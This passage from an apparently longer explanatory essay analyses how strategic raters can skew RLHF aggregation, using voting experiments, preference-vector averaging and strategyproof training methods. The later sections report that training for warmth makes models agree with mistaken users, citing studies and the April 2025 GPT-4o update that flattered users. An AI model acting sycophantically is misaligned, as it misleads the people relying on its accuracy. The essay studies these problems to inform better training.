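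One third of the students used the plain average. Another third used a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest votes and averages the other three, and the rest used the median. Under the plain average, outcomes were on average 4.6 points from the equilibrium prediction and 8.5 points from the result of honest voting. For the two averaging rules, a statistical fit gave the equilibrium prediction 77% of the weight and the honest one 23%. The students did not vote fully strategically, even though the consequences of every vote were on screen.

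The same experiment tested trimming, a common remedy for exaggeration that discards the most extreme votes before averaging the rest. Louis and colleagues prove that nearly everyone should still vote at the extremes unless trimming leaves only the median. As trimming increases, the outcome moves towards the median voter's ideal point. In the laboratory, its average distance from that point fell from 17.0 under the plain average to 13.3 under the trimmed mean and 2.3 under the median rule.

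Dropping the top and bottom votes can remove a minority's influence. If one voter in five wants 0.9 and the other four want 0.1, strategic voting gives 0.2 under the plain average. Dropping the top and bottom votes changes the outcome to 0.1, which is what the majority wants. A developer who discards unusual labels to protect a model from manipulation could remove a small minority's influence in the same way.

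### When the best vote is hard to find

In the most useful experiment for thinking about raters, some participants' best votes were far from obvious. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had 120 participants vote in groups of five on how to divide 100 units of money among three projects. Half of the participants used the average rule. Each participant was assigned an ideal division and earned more the closer the result came to it. They voted for five rounds knowing only their own ideal division, then for three rounds knowing everyone's. After each round they saw the outcome but not the individual votes.

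Under the average rule, honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth when participants had no information about others. Overall, 36% of votes matched the equilibrium that Puppe and Rollmann considered the most natural one to settle on, and 49% matched it or came close. Matches were more common when participants knew each other's preferences.

In most cases the equilibrium vote was to put all the money on one's favorite project. One set of preferences was an exception, and only 11% of votes in it matched the equilibrium. One participant in that set wanted to give the three projects 15, 30 and 55 units. The natural way to exaggerate was to put all 100 units on the third project, but this participant's best vote was to put them all on the second, because in equilibrium three others put everything on the third and a fourth put everything on the first.

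If the other four vote as the equilibrium predicts, the experiment's payoff formula gives this participant about 42 points for putting everything on the second project and about 25 for an honest vote. Putting everything on the favourite project, the obvious but wrong way to exaggerate, earns about 22, slightly less than an honest vote.

People still voted strategically when the equilibrium was hard to see. With the same preferences, 28% of votes were best responses to the previous round's result, compared with 47% across all sets of preferences. Participants could work out a best response from the last outcome and their own last vote. They knew from the rule exactly how much their vote had contributed to the outcome, and they could try again a minute later.

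The other half of the participants used a rule that made it harder to see how votes affected results. The rule takes the median proposal for each project and scales the three medians up or down so that they add to 100. In one group, a participant wanted 20, 20 and 60 units. If everyone voted honestly, the medians would be 10, 10 and 60, which scale up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. The participant could get exactly the division they wanted by asking for 35, 35 and 30 instead. The medians would then be 10, 10 and 30, which double to 20, 20 and 60.

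To get 60 units for the third project, this person had to ask for 30. Nobody given such an opportunity found it, even in the rounds when they knew everyone's preferences. The rule takes one line to state, and its only complication is a final rescaling. A label affects a chatbot's behaviour through a fitted reward model and a second round of training, and raters don't get even a one-line description of this process.

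In all of these experiments, people were told how the group would combine their votes. Most AI raters instead face opaque aggregation, which Louis and colleagues say still needs study. Aggregation is opaque, for instance, when voting is secret and a third party does the averaging.

### Voting outside the laboratory

Knowing the rule may not be enough to make people strategic when little is at stake for them. In *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) invited 510 students to decide how to divide real donations between a campus bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Each group of 17 students had €100 to give away. Half the groups used the average vote and half used the median, and the invitation explained the rule. In total, 140 students voted.

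Votes were no more spread out under the average rule than under the median rule, although theory predicts extreme votes only under the average rule. Of the 74 people who voted under the average rule, five said they had not voted for what they truly wanted. Four of those five had cast a vote at or near the one that would serve them best, given what they believed about the others. So a few people reasoned as the theory says, but most apparently just stated their preference.

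Under the average rule, 81% of the students also overestimated the impact of their vote, by the researchers' classification. A typical vote moved the result by about €4.50. The students expected nearly nine people in their group to vote, when the true average was about five. Since each vote counts for less when more people vote, this mistake should have led them to underestimate their impact.

Unlike the laboratory votes, this one happened only once, did not affect anyone's pay, and was voluntary. The study cannot separate the effects of these differences, and its sample is small. Still, people who rate chatbot answers are more like these students than like the participants in Cyprus, because they have no assigned payoff and no practice rounds.

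### What AI raters know

Paid annotators are told how to judge answers, but this doesn't teach them what their judgements will do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Their guidelines for borderline cases were to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. This guidance was about the answers themselves, not how choosing one would affect the model. OpenAI also selected contractors partly by how often their judgements agreed with its researchers', so contractors who wanted the work had a reason to guess the company's preferences instead of expressing their own.

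Ordinary users know even less about how their ratings are used. OpenAI says it may train on ChatGPT conversations, but a user cannot tell from this whether a particular thumbs down will enter training, how much it will count or how it will change the model.

Users have only one of the two pieces of information that a voter needs. They can see whether the current model is too blunt or too cautious for them, much as Puppe and Rollmann's laboratory participants could see the last result. But they cannot see what their own labels contributed. The next model may arrive months later, after the developer has also changed the data, the training method and the written guidelines, so comparing the two models would not show what a single thumbs down had done.

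People try to steer automated systems when they have some idea how the systems respond. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and told participants different things about its recommendation algorithm. Participants who were told that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as participants who were told that it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour to recommendation systems in everyday life. Some ignored things they liked in order to avoid getting too much of the same.

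This makes it risky to assume that raters will stay honest simply because they are not economists. A sentence of explanation was enough to change what people did, so strategy depends heavily on what people believe about the system. However, a music recommender adapts to one person, who soon hears the result. In a shared policy, each rater's effect mixes with everyone else's, so raters have less to gain from steering the policy and less chance to learn how.

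### Could developers show raters the effect of a label?

*Influence functions* offer a partial answer. They estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without training it again. For a label $i$, the usual estimate is

$$I_i = -\nabla L_{\text{target}}^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i$$

The term $\ell_i$ measures how badly the reward model fits label $i$, and $L_{\text{target}}$ measures how badly it fits a separate set of judgements chosen as the standard. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which each error grows fastest as the model's parameters change, and $H$ describes how the total training error curves around the fitted model. If $I_i$ is negative, giving label $i$ more weight should bring the reward model closer to the standard.

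Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, reduced the compute needed for the calculation enough to make it practical for reward models built on large language models. They used it to detect biased labels and to help labelers bring their strategy closer to an expert's. In principle, a developer could instead use a rater's own considered judgements as the standard and tell that rater which labels serve them.

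Such a tool would still estimate only the effect on the reward model, while the rater cares about the policy that the next stage of training produces. Its estimates also hold only for small changes to the labels already collected, so they might mislead a large group whose members all changed their labels at once. Running the calculation requires access to the reward model and the data, which in practice only the developer has.

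### Is an honest label good enough?

Honest labeling is a sensible default for a rater who knows little about the system. Labeling the diplomatic answer as better raises its score relative to the blunt one, and in the three-project experiment an honest vote did better than a badly aimed exaggeration. This gives some support to the view that if raters simply choose the answers they like, the model should come to produce more of them.

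An honest label can still work against the rater in a fairly ordinary case. Suppose a rater's ideal level of bluntness is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the current model sits at 0.2. The interface shows one answer at 0.3 and another at 1. The rater honestly prefers the first, since it is closer to 0.6. If the reward model learns from this choice that less blunt is better, the label pushes the model further from what the rater wants. Choosing the answer they liked less would have served them better. A reward model that could represent a preference for moderate bluntness might avoid this mistake, but the rater can't know which kind the developer has trained. Labels can also change a model's behaviour on subjects the rater never considered.

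The reply also changes the argument it is meant to defend, which was supposed to hold even when everyone exaggerates. If raters are honest because they cannot work out how to exaggerate, the protection lasts only while they all remain equally ignorant.

The table shows how much uneven knowledge of the rule matters under the average rule, again with a 30% minority and a majority that wants 0.1. In each case, the groups that understand the rule exaggerate and the others vote honestly.

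| Who exaggerates | Minority wants 0.9 | Minority wants 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Only the majority | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Only the minority | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Everyone | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A minority that wants 0.9 gains only 0.03 by learning to exaggerate, because its honest votes are already close to the limit. A minority that wants 0.6 has much more to gain. If only the majority knows how to exaggerate, the outcome is 0.18, which is 0.08 above what majority voting would give. If the minority knows too, the outcome is 0.20 above the majority voting result. Groups with moderate wishes lose the most by not knowing how to exaggerate, because their honest votes leave most of their possible influence unused.

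The groups that learn how labels affect a model may not be the ones that the minority-protection argument is meant to help. A company that cares how chatbots describe its products could hire engineers to train copies of an open model on different sets of labels and compare the results. A small language community or a scattered religious minority probably could not do the same. The first raters to learn which labels serve them will tend to be those with money, technical skill or a strong interest in the result.

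A group could also organise to increase its weight, which the voting model treats as fixed. With equal weights, a 5% minority that wants 0.9 gains nothing from strategic averaging when everyone else wants 0.1. If its members submit five times as many ratings per person as others and the developer counts every rating equally, they supply about 21% of the ratings, and the average rises from 0.10 to 0.21. Both neglected minorities and lobbies could gain influence this way.

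Developers could narrow the gap by publishing how they use ratings and giving everyone the same tools to see their effects. This would help groups that lack the resources to find out for themselves, but it might hurt very small minorities, because a majority that understands how ratings are used can completely cancel out the minority's ratings.

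## What if people vote on a model's values instead of its actions?

Averaging might not protect raters even if they knew exactly what their labels did. People in the school budget vote are voting on the outcome itself, while raters in RLHF influence how much weight a reward model gives to qualities such as brevity or warmth. The reward model then uses those weights to rank answers that no rater has seen. People who want to steer the weights can exaggerate in ways that a budget vote does not allow, and a minority can lose everything as a result.

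### Averaging preference vectors

The idea of averaging people's values comes partly from research on self-driving cars. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment with millions of participants, people chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable accident. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed describing each outcome by features such as how many people die and whether they are pedestrians or passengers. They used each participant's choices to infer a list of weights on those features, called a *preference vector*. An outcome's score for that person is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. They averaged the vectors to combine people's views, and a car would choose the outcome with the higher score under the average.

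Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how a minority would fare under this rule. They assume that everyone can report a preference vector directly, so that any unfairness must come from the averaging. Doubling all of a person's weights would not change any of their choices, so only the direction of a vector matters, and every reported vector has length one. The population has two groups, and the members of each group all want the same thing. If the minority has a share $\alpha$ and reports $s_D$, and the majority reports $s_A$, the combined vector is

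$$\theta_C = \frac{\alpha s_D + (1-\alpha) s_A}{\lVert \alpha s_D + (1-\alpha) s_A \rVert}$$

The denominator is the length of the average, so the result has length one again. Each group wants $\theta_C$ to point as close as possible to the direction of its own true vector, $\theta_D$ for the minority and $\theta_A$ for the majority.

The angle between two groups' vectors shows how often the groups disagree. If the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction, the groups rank the options differently in a share of cases equal to the angle divided by 180°. Groups whose vectors are 90° apart disagree on about half of all comparisons, and groups whose vectors are 150° apart disagree on about five in six.

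### What honest reports give a minority

Imagine a chatbot whose answers vary in brevity and warmth. A 70% majority cares only about brevity, so its vector is (1, 0), and a 30% minority cares only about warmth, so its vector is (0, 1). These are 90° apart. If everyone reports honestly, the average is (0.7, 0.3), which points 23.2° away from the majority's vector. The minority's share of wins in disputed cases is this angle divided by the angle between the groups:

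$$\frac{\angle(\theta_C, \theta_A)}{\angle(\theta_D, \theta_A)} = \frac{23.2°}{90°} \approx 26\%$$

The more the minority disagrees with the majority, the smaller the share of disputes it wins. If the minority also dislikes brevity, and its vector is (−0.87, 0.5), the groups are 150° apart. The average is then (0.44, 0.15), which is only 18.8° from the majority's vector, and the minority wins about 12.5% of disputes.

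On a line, honest averaging moves the outcome 30% of the way from the majority's ideal point to the minority's, however far apart they are. Here, the part of the minority's vector that directly opposes the majority's has little effect on the outcome. If the two were exact opposites, the average would be 0.4 times the majority's vector. It would be shorter but point the same way, so the car or chatbot would side with the majority every time.

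### How the majority cancels the minority's pull

With strategic reports, the minority loses even the 26%. In the 90° case, the majority can report (0.90, −0.43) instead of (1, 0). In other words, it claims to dislike warmth, although it is actually indifferent to it. If the minority still reports (0, 1), the average is

$$0.7 \times (0.90, -0.43) + 0.3 \times (0, 1) \approx (0.63, 0)$$

This points exactly where the majority wants, so the majority wins every dispute.

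The minority has no better reply. Feffer and colleagues prove that it can turn the average away from the majority's report by at most

$$\sin^{-1}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

which is 25.4° for a 30% minority. The majority has turned its own report by exactly 25.4° in the other direction. These reports therefore form a *pure* equilibrium, in which each group makes one definite report instead of choosing at random among several. In coordinates where the majority's true vector is (1, 0) and the minority's lies above the horizontal axis, the equilibrium reports are

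$$s_D = (0, 1), \qquad s_A = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\sqrt{1-2\alpha},\; -\alpha\right)$$

Whatever the minority reports, the majority can cancel it with a report like this. So in any pure equilibrium, the combined vector is the majority's true vector, and the minority has no influence on it.

The table applies these formulas to a 30% minority at various angles. The last three columns show the percentage of disputes it wins.

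| Angle between groups | Comparisons in dispute | Everyone honest | Only the minority strategic | Both strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% | 84.6% | 0% |
| 60° | 33% | 28.3% | 42.3% | 0% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% | 28.2% | 0% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% | 21.1% | 0% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 16.9% | 0% |
| 170° | 94% | 4.3% | 14.9% | no pure equilibrium |

If the majority stays honest, a minority that disagrees only mildly can win most disputes, because a turn of 25.4° brings the result almost to the minority's vector. But the majority can remove that gain completely by responding.

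### Why the limit on reports gives no protection

When people vote on a line, the ends of the scale protect a minority. Preference vectors also have a limit, since nobody can report a vector longer than one. That limit stops one person from counting for more than another, but it doesn't stop a majority from exaggerating its direction. Whichever way the majority's true vector points, its members can always report one turned further away from the minority's. The majority had the same freedom in the budget vote when the scale ran from −0.5 to 1.5.

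The minority can push the average sideways by at most 0.3, and the majority by at most 0.7. The majority needs only 0.3 of its push to cancel the minority's effect, and has enough left to set the direction.

A ballot that barred negative weights could restore the protection, because the majority in the 90° case could no longer claim to dislike warmth. Its best report would be its honest one, (1, 0), and the minority would keep its 26%. But this would work only because both groups' true vectors lie at the edges of what the ballot allows. A majority that wanted (0.91, 0.41), which is about 24° from (1, 0), could cancel the minority's pull by reporting (1, 0). Raters who really did dislike warmth would also be unable to report it.

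Feffer and colleagues conclude that averaging preference vectors is fundamentally different from averaging votes on outcomes. A minority may therefore do much worse when people vote on an AI model's values than when they vote on a budget.

### When the groups are almost opposites

For a 30% minority, a pure equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than about 154.6°, which is 180° minus the 25.4° turn. At larger angles, the minority can approach its own vector from either side of the circle, and the majority cannot block both approaches at once.

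Suppose the majority's vector is at 0° and the minority's is at 170°. If the majority turns its report to −25.4° to cancel a pull towards positive angles, the minority does better by pulling towards negative angles. It can bring the average to about −51°, which is 139° from its own vector instead of 170°. The majority would then want to switch to +25.4°, the minority would switch back, and so on. When the majority guesses the direction of the pull wrong, the minority wins about 24% of disputes, compared with 4.3% if everyone were honest.

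A minority that opposes the majority almost completely may therefore do better than one that disagrees more moderately. This gives the minority little protection, though, because its gains depend on staying unpredictable to the majority, and the model's values would swing from one round of voting to the next.

### Do the groups need to be so tidy?

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that a group can be treated as a single player even if its members don't coordinate, provided the members know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. A rater with little weight can turn the average furthest by reporting a vector at right angles to it. If the average pointed somewhere between the groups' true vectors, the 70% of raters in the majority would push it towards their group's vector and the 30% in the minority would push it towards theirs, so it would keep turning until it reached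 the majority's vector.

The model also assumes that everyone within a group wants the same thing. Feffer and colleagues chose this assumption for simplicity and say that the problem would not simply disappear in a more varied population. A small example supports them. Five people of equal weight want directions of 0°, 10°, 20°, 60° and 80°. In equilibrium, the two who want less than 20° and the two who want more report opposite directions, both at right angles to 20°, and cancel each other out. The result is therefore 20°, which the person in the middle reports honestly.

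The outcome here is the median of what people want. On a line, the median also includes phantom voters, who help the minority by pulling the outcome towards the middle of the scale. A circle of directions has no ends or middle, so it has no phantom voters.

Adding features doesn't help the minority either, at least with two groups. Real answers differ in far more than two ways, but the two groups' true vectors always lie in a single plane, and Feffer and colleagues prove that any pure equilibrium must lie in that plane too. If the majority's report pointed out of the plane, the minority would do better to use all its influence to move the average directly towards its own vector than to help bring the majority back into the plane. With three or more groups, the true vectors need not share a plane, and the proof does not cover that case.

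### When a single rater can spoil the result

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* studies a model closer to actual training, in which labelers compare answers instead of reporting vectors. Each of the $k$ labelers has a true preference vector of length at most $B$ and judges $n$ pairs of answers, choosing according to the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic labeler makes up a different vector and labels the pairs as someone with that vector would. The developer tries to maximise the labelers' average welfare. Length now matters because a longer vector represents stronger preferences.

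MaxMin-RLHF, one of the methods the paper tests, is designed to do as well as possible for the worst-off labeler. A labeler can exploit this by pretending to be badly off, even though the method seems to favor minorities. The paper's example has two labelers, and the features can again be read as brevity and warmth. The first labeler cares only about brevity, with a vector of (1, 0), and the second cares equally about both, with (½, ½). The model can give a balanced answer with features (½, ½) or a terse one with features (¾, 0).

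| | Balanced answer | Terse answer |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler's true value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second labeler's true value | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| First labeler's value after misreporting (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |

With honest labels, the worst-off labeler gets 0.5 from the balanced answer and 0.375 from the terse one, so the method selects the balanced answer. If the first labeler pretends to hate warmth, the balanced answer appears worthless to them and the method selects the terse one instead. This raises the first labeler's true value from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's to 0.375. If the model could mix the two answers, the lie would make it give the terse one about 57% of the time, and the first labeler would still benefit.

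The damage can be much greater under a method that maximises average reward. The paper proves that one strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by reporting a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about. In a version with eleven labelers and $B = 1$, ten care mildly about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each, and the eleventh cares only about the use of semicolons. No one cares whether an answer contains emoji.

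The model can give an accurate answer, which scores 0.9999 on accuracy and 0 on everything else, or a silly one, which scores 0.01 on semicolons and 0.99995 on emoji. The accurate answer is worth about 1 to the group, and the silly one is worth 0.01. But if the eleventh labeler claims to care about emoji with a weight of 1, the silly answer appears to be worth 0.99995, slightly more than the accurate one's 0.9999. The model then gives the silly answer, and the group loses 99% of its welfare while one person gains 0.01.

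This works because the ten honest labelers have weak preferences and the dishonest one claims the strongest preference allowed. When two answers differ by one unit, a labeler with a weight of 0.1 chooses almost at random, picking the preferred answer 52.5% of the time, while a labeler with a weight of 1 picks it 73% of the time. The dishonest labeler only has to favour emoji more consistently than the others favour accuracy.

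If the other ten also exaggerated by reporting weights of 1, the accurate answer would appear to be worth about 10 and would win easily. The example shows how one strategic rater can exploit honest ones. A minority faces a different danger when everyone exaggerates.

### The cost of making honesty the best policy

A developer might respond by requiring a strategyproof method. The paper proves that, without further assumptions, any such method with $k$ labelers loses at least $(k-1)/k$ of the best achievable welfare in the worst case, which is at least 90% with ten labelers.

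The proof treats each possible answer as a candidate in an election, with its own separate feature, so that labelers can rank the answers in any order. A strategyproof training method then yields a strategyproof voting rule, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that very few such rules exist. If the rule may use chance, it must be a lottery over rules that always follow one particular voter and rules that only ever choose between two fixed candidates.

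Suppose ten raters each have a favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. All ten also like the same second choice, a compromise worth 0.99 to each. The compromise is worth 9.9 in total, and each favourite about 1. A method that follows one rater, even one picked at random, never chooses the compromise, so it achieves only about a tenth of the possible welfare. Rules restricted to two fixed answers will usually miss the compromise too when there are many possible answers.

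Real preferences may pose less of a problem than this. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analysed people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In all four datasets, a strategyproof rule that follows a randomly chosen person lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare. Their worst case, in which a few people care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose, did not arise in the data. But a developer cannot count on that for every question, and a small group with intense preferences is the kind of minority that might need protection.

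### Taking the median of people's values

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also proposes a method that avoids the worst of this loss under extra assumptions. It is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. For each labeler, the developer finds the preference vector that makes that person's labels most probable, then draws a region around it that probably contains the vector the person labelled by. The developer next considers every way of picking one vector from each region and takes the median of the picked vectors, feature by feature. This gives a set of possible medians, $\mathscr{C}$. The method chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of them:

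$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\theta \in \mathscr{C}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\langle \theta, \phi(s, \pi(s)) \rangle\right]$$

Here $s$ is a prompt, $\phi$ gives the features of the policy's answer to it, and the angle brackets stand for the weighted sum of those features. Pessimism here means using the least favourable median, which guards against policies that look good only because of errors in the estimates.

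The method discourages lying only if the model can adjust each feature independently. The best policy then sets a feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative. Only the sign of each median matters, so raters in effect hold a separate yes-or-no vote on every feature. Someone who likes warmth cannot get more of it by pretending to dislike it or by exaggerating how much they like it, because neither can turn a negative median positive.

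This assumption is hard to meet, since a chatbot can't be as brief as possible and as thorough as possible in the same answer. When features conflict, raters can again gain by lying. Suppose a model must choose between a brief answer and a thorough one, and three raters give brevity and thoroughness weights of (0.6, 0.5), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.8). The medians are 0.6 and 0.8, so the thorough answer wins. But the first rater prefers brevity, and can make the brief answer win by reporting (0.9, 0.5), which raises the median for brevity to 0.9.

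Even when features are independent, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can flip a sign. The most that labeler $i$ can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to

$$\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of labels per person, leaving out a logarithmic term. The factor $\kappa_i$ is large if the pairs shown to that labeler say little about some of the policies the model might adopt. If a rater saw hardly any answers that differed in warmth, for example, the developer could not estimate their view of warmth reliably. The guarantee therefore depends on which pairs the developer shows each person, as well as on how many.

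The bound on lost welfare has two parts, which grow roughly as $\sqrt{d/k}$ and $k\sqrt{d/n}$. With 40 labelers, about the number OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, and only ten features, the first part is 0.5, ignoring constants. Each person would have to supply about 1.6 million labels to bring the second part down to 0.1. The actual loss may be far smaller than these upper limits, but we can learn little from the guarantee about a labelling project of realistic size.

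### Why median rules follow the majority

If the developer takes the median of people's values, the result can resist manipulation and still ignore a minority completely, as in the earlier example with three raters.

With a 70% majority at (1, 0) and a 30% minority at (0, 1), the median weight is 1 for brevity and 0 for warmth, which is exactly the majority's vector. Feffer and colleagues point out that taking the median of each feature may be worse than averaging in this respect, because the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

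The *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported vectors, does no better, because if more than half of the reports are identical, that shared vector is the geometric median. It also doesn't reliably reward honesty. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues show in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that it is not even approximately strategyproof in general, although it can come close when there are many users.

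The pessimistic median is supposed to approach the policy with the highest average welfare as the numbers of labelers and labels grow. This seems hard to reconcile with the minority's total defeat. The proof assumes that the median of many people's weights is close to their mean, which is correct if preferences are spread symmetrically around the mean but fails for lopsided populations.

Suppose 70% of raters like emoji a little, with a weight of 0.2, and 30% strongly dislike them, with a weight of −0.8. The mean is −0.1, so average welfare is highest with as few emoji as possible. The median is 0.2, so the method makes the model use as many as possible. Adding raters from the same population makes this mistake more certain. The promise of near-optimal welfare therefore fails when a minority has the most at stake.

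### One rater's power and a group's power

In Feffer and colleagues' model the majority determines the whole outcome, while in the other model a single rater can, mainly because people can exaggerate different things in each. Feffer and colleagues fix the length of every report, so influence depends on how many people agree, and a lone rater can do little. In the other model, people can overstate how strongly they feel, and in the most alarming example only one person does. Once everyone claims the strongest preferences allowed, their reports all have the same length, and influence again depends on how many people agree.

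Neither model gives a minority a proportional share. A 30% minority wins less than 30% of disputes when everyone reports honestly and the reports are averaged, none when everyone is strategic below the 155° limit, and none under the median. When it gains more, this is because others are honest or have guessed wrong, and the gain does not reflect the group's size.

How much this matters depends on whether people's vectors point in different directions. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that they do for trolley problems and for chatbot answers, in a dataset with 2,387 annotators. In the kidney and food donation data, people mostly agreed on the direction but differed in how strongly they felt. The conflicts that Feffer and colleagues describe are therefore more likely over a chatbot's behaviour than over questions like kidney or food donation.

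### Who chooses the features?

Both models take the list of features as known, and the units used to measure those features can affect who wins. If answers vary three times as much in warmth as in brevity, averaging honest votes lets the minority that prefers warmth win about 58% of disputes instead of 26%. If answers vary a third as much in warmth as in brevity, the minority wins about 9%. A developer could therefore change the balance between the groups without changing any votes, by rescaling a feature or choosing different answers to compare. Rescaling would not protect the minority from a majority that votes strategically, which could still cancel the minority's influence.

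Standard RLHF also doesn't directly average raters' preference vectors, because it pools their labels. If all raters judge similar pairs and their preferences are so weak that their choices are nearly random, the fitted weights are close to the average of their vectors. The match is looser when preferences are stronger, so the exact percentages here do not apply to a real chatbot.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume fixed features. They note that their guarantees hold exactly only if training leaves the model's internal representation of answers unchanged and adjusts just the weights on top. If training also changes the representation, or if the features omit something people care about, the guarantees apply only to an approximation, and they leave the size of that error to future work. Developers usually update much more of a language model than a final layer of weights, so a rater's labels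 can change what the features are as well as how much each one counts.

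## What happens when training generalises beyond the labelled examples?

If the average vote on the school budget rises by 0.1, the minority's schools get another 10% of the money and nothing else changes. A label's effect on a chatbot isn't fixed in this way, because it changes the scores of answers no rater has seen and can reward traits that merely accompany the one the rater liked. The last stage of training then favours whatever scores highest, including answers the reward model overrates. A minority's labels may therefore change the model by more or less than the group's share, or in ways nobody in the group wanted.

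### A preference for warmth that also produces agreement

Suppose raters choose the warmer of two answers 73% of the time, which puts warm answers 1 point ahead. Nobody asks the raters whether a chatbot should agree with users who are wrong. When a user states a false belief, the starting model agrees half the time overall, and four-fifths of the time when its answer is warm. The table shows how training with β at 1 changes the model's answers to such users.

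| Answer to a mistaken user | Starting model | Reward for warmth only | Reward split between warmth and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, agrees | 40% | 58.5% | 59.8% |
| Warm, corrects | 10% | 14.6% | 9.1% |
| Cool, agrees | 10% | 5.4% | 9.1% |
| Cool, corrects | 40% | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| **All answers that agree** | 50% | 63.9% | 68.9% |

In the "warmth only" column, the raters compared answers that differed only in warmth. The reward model learned their preference exactly and does not reward agreement. The trained model still agrees with mistaken users 64% of the time, because most of the warm answers it can generate also express agreement.

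Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for side effects like this. With β as the penalty strength, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $g$ is 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it does not, though it could stand for any other trait. The left side is the change in how often the model agrees. The covariance on the right is positive if, among the starting model's answers, those that agree tend to score higher. A trait can therefore spread even if no rater has judged it, as long as it occurs alongside something that scores well.

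In the last column, the raters saw pairs in which the warm answer also agreed with the user. They did not know the user was wrong, so they chose on warmth alone. Warmth and agreement explain these labels equally well, and here the reward model gives half a point to each. Agreement rises to 69%, and warmth reaches 69% instead of the 73% it would have reached with all the credit.

A minority might like warmth but dislike false agreement twice as much. If a warm answer is worth 1 to them and a falsely agreeing one is worth −2, the starting model is worth −0.50 to them on these questions. Training lowers this to −0.55 if the reward is for warmth only and to −0.69 if it is split. If they exaggerate the lead of warm answers from 1 point to 2, the warmth-only figure falls further, to −0.58. They would have done better not to express their preference for warmth at all.

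Better labels would not necessarily solve this. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse how preference training comes to reward irrelevant traits. Training can reward such a trait because preferred answers contain more of it on average, or because it correlates with a trait that matters. In a plain summary of the work, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) stress that this happens even with unlimited data and no wrong labels.

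Stronger optimisation can also reverse the direction of a side effect. Suppose correcting answers always score 0.5, while 98% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 2% score 3 because the reward model badly overrates them. Corrections score higher on average, so a group that looked only at average scores would expect training to reduce agreement. If the starting model agrees half the time, training with β = 1 does reduce it, to 46%. With stronger optimisation, at β = 0.5, the few overrated answers become so common that agreement rises to 77%. Shapira and colleagues give a similar theoretical example.

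### Side effects in trained models

Warmth and agreement go together in real models. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote the chatbot's side of real conversations in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same. They then *fine-tuned* five language models on the result, which means they trained the finished models further on this small, specific set of examples. They tested the models on questions with checkable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

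The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the originals. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief and 11.9 points when they said they were sad. A developer who relied on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics would have missed the problem, because the warm models did about as well on them as before, apart from a drop in general knowledge in the smallest one.

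The researchers also trained three of the models on "cold" rewrites of the same conversations. The change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Under the average rule, lowering a vote by some amount exactly undoes raising it by that amount. But training the models to be warmer reduced their accuracy, while training them to be colder mostly left it unchanged or improved it.

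These models learned from example answers, so the experiment gives little evidence about how reward models treat raters' preferences. To test that directly, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions.

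The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. The scores predicted how behaviour would change as the number of answers grew. The model agreed more often on questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

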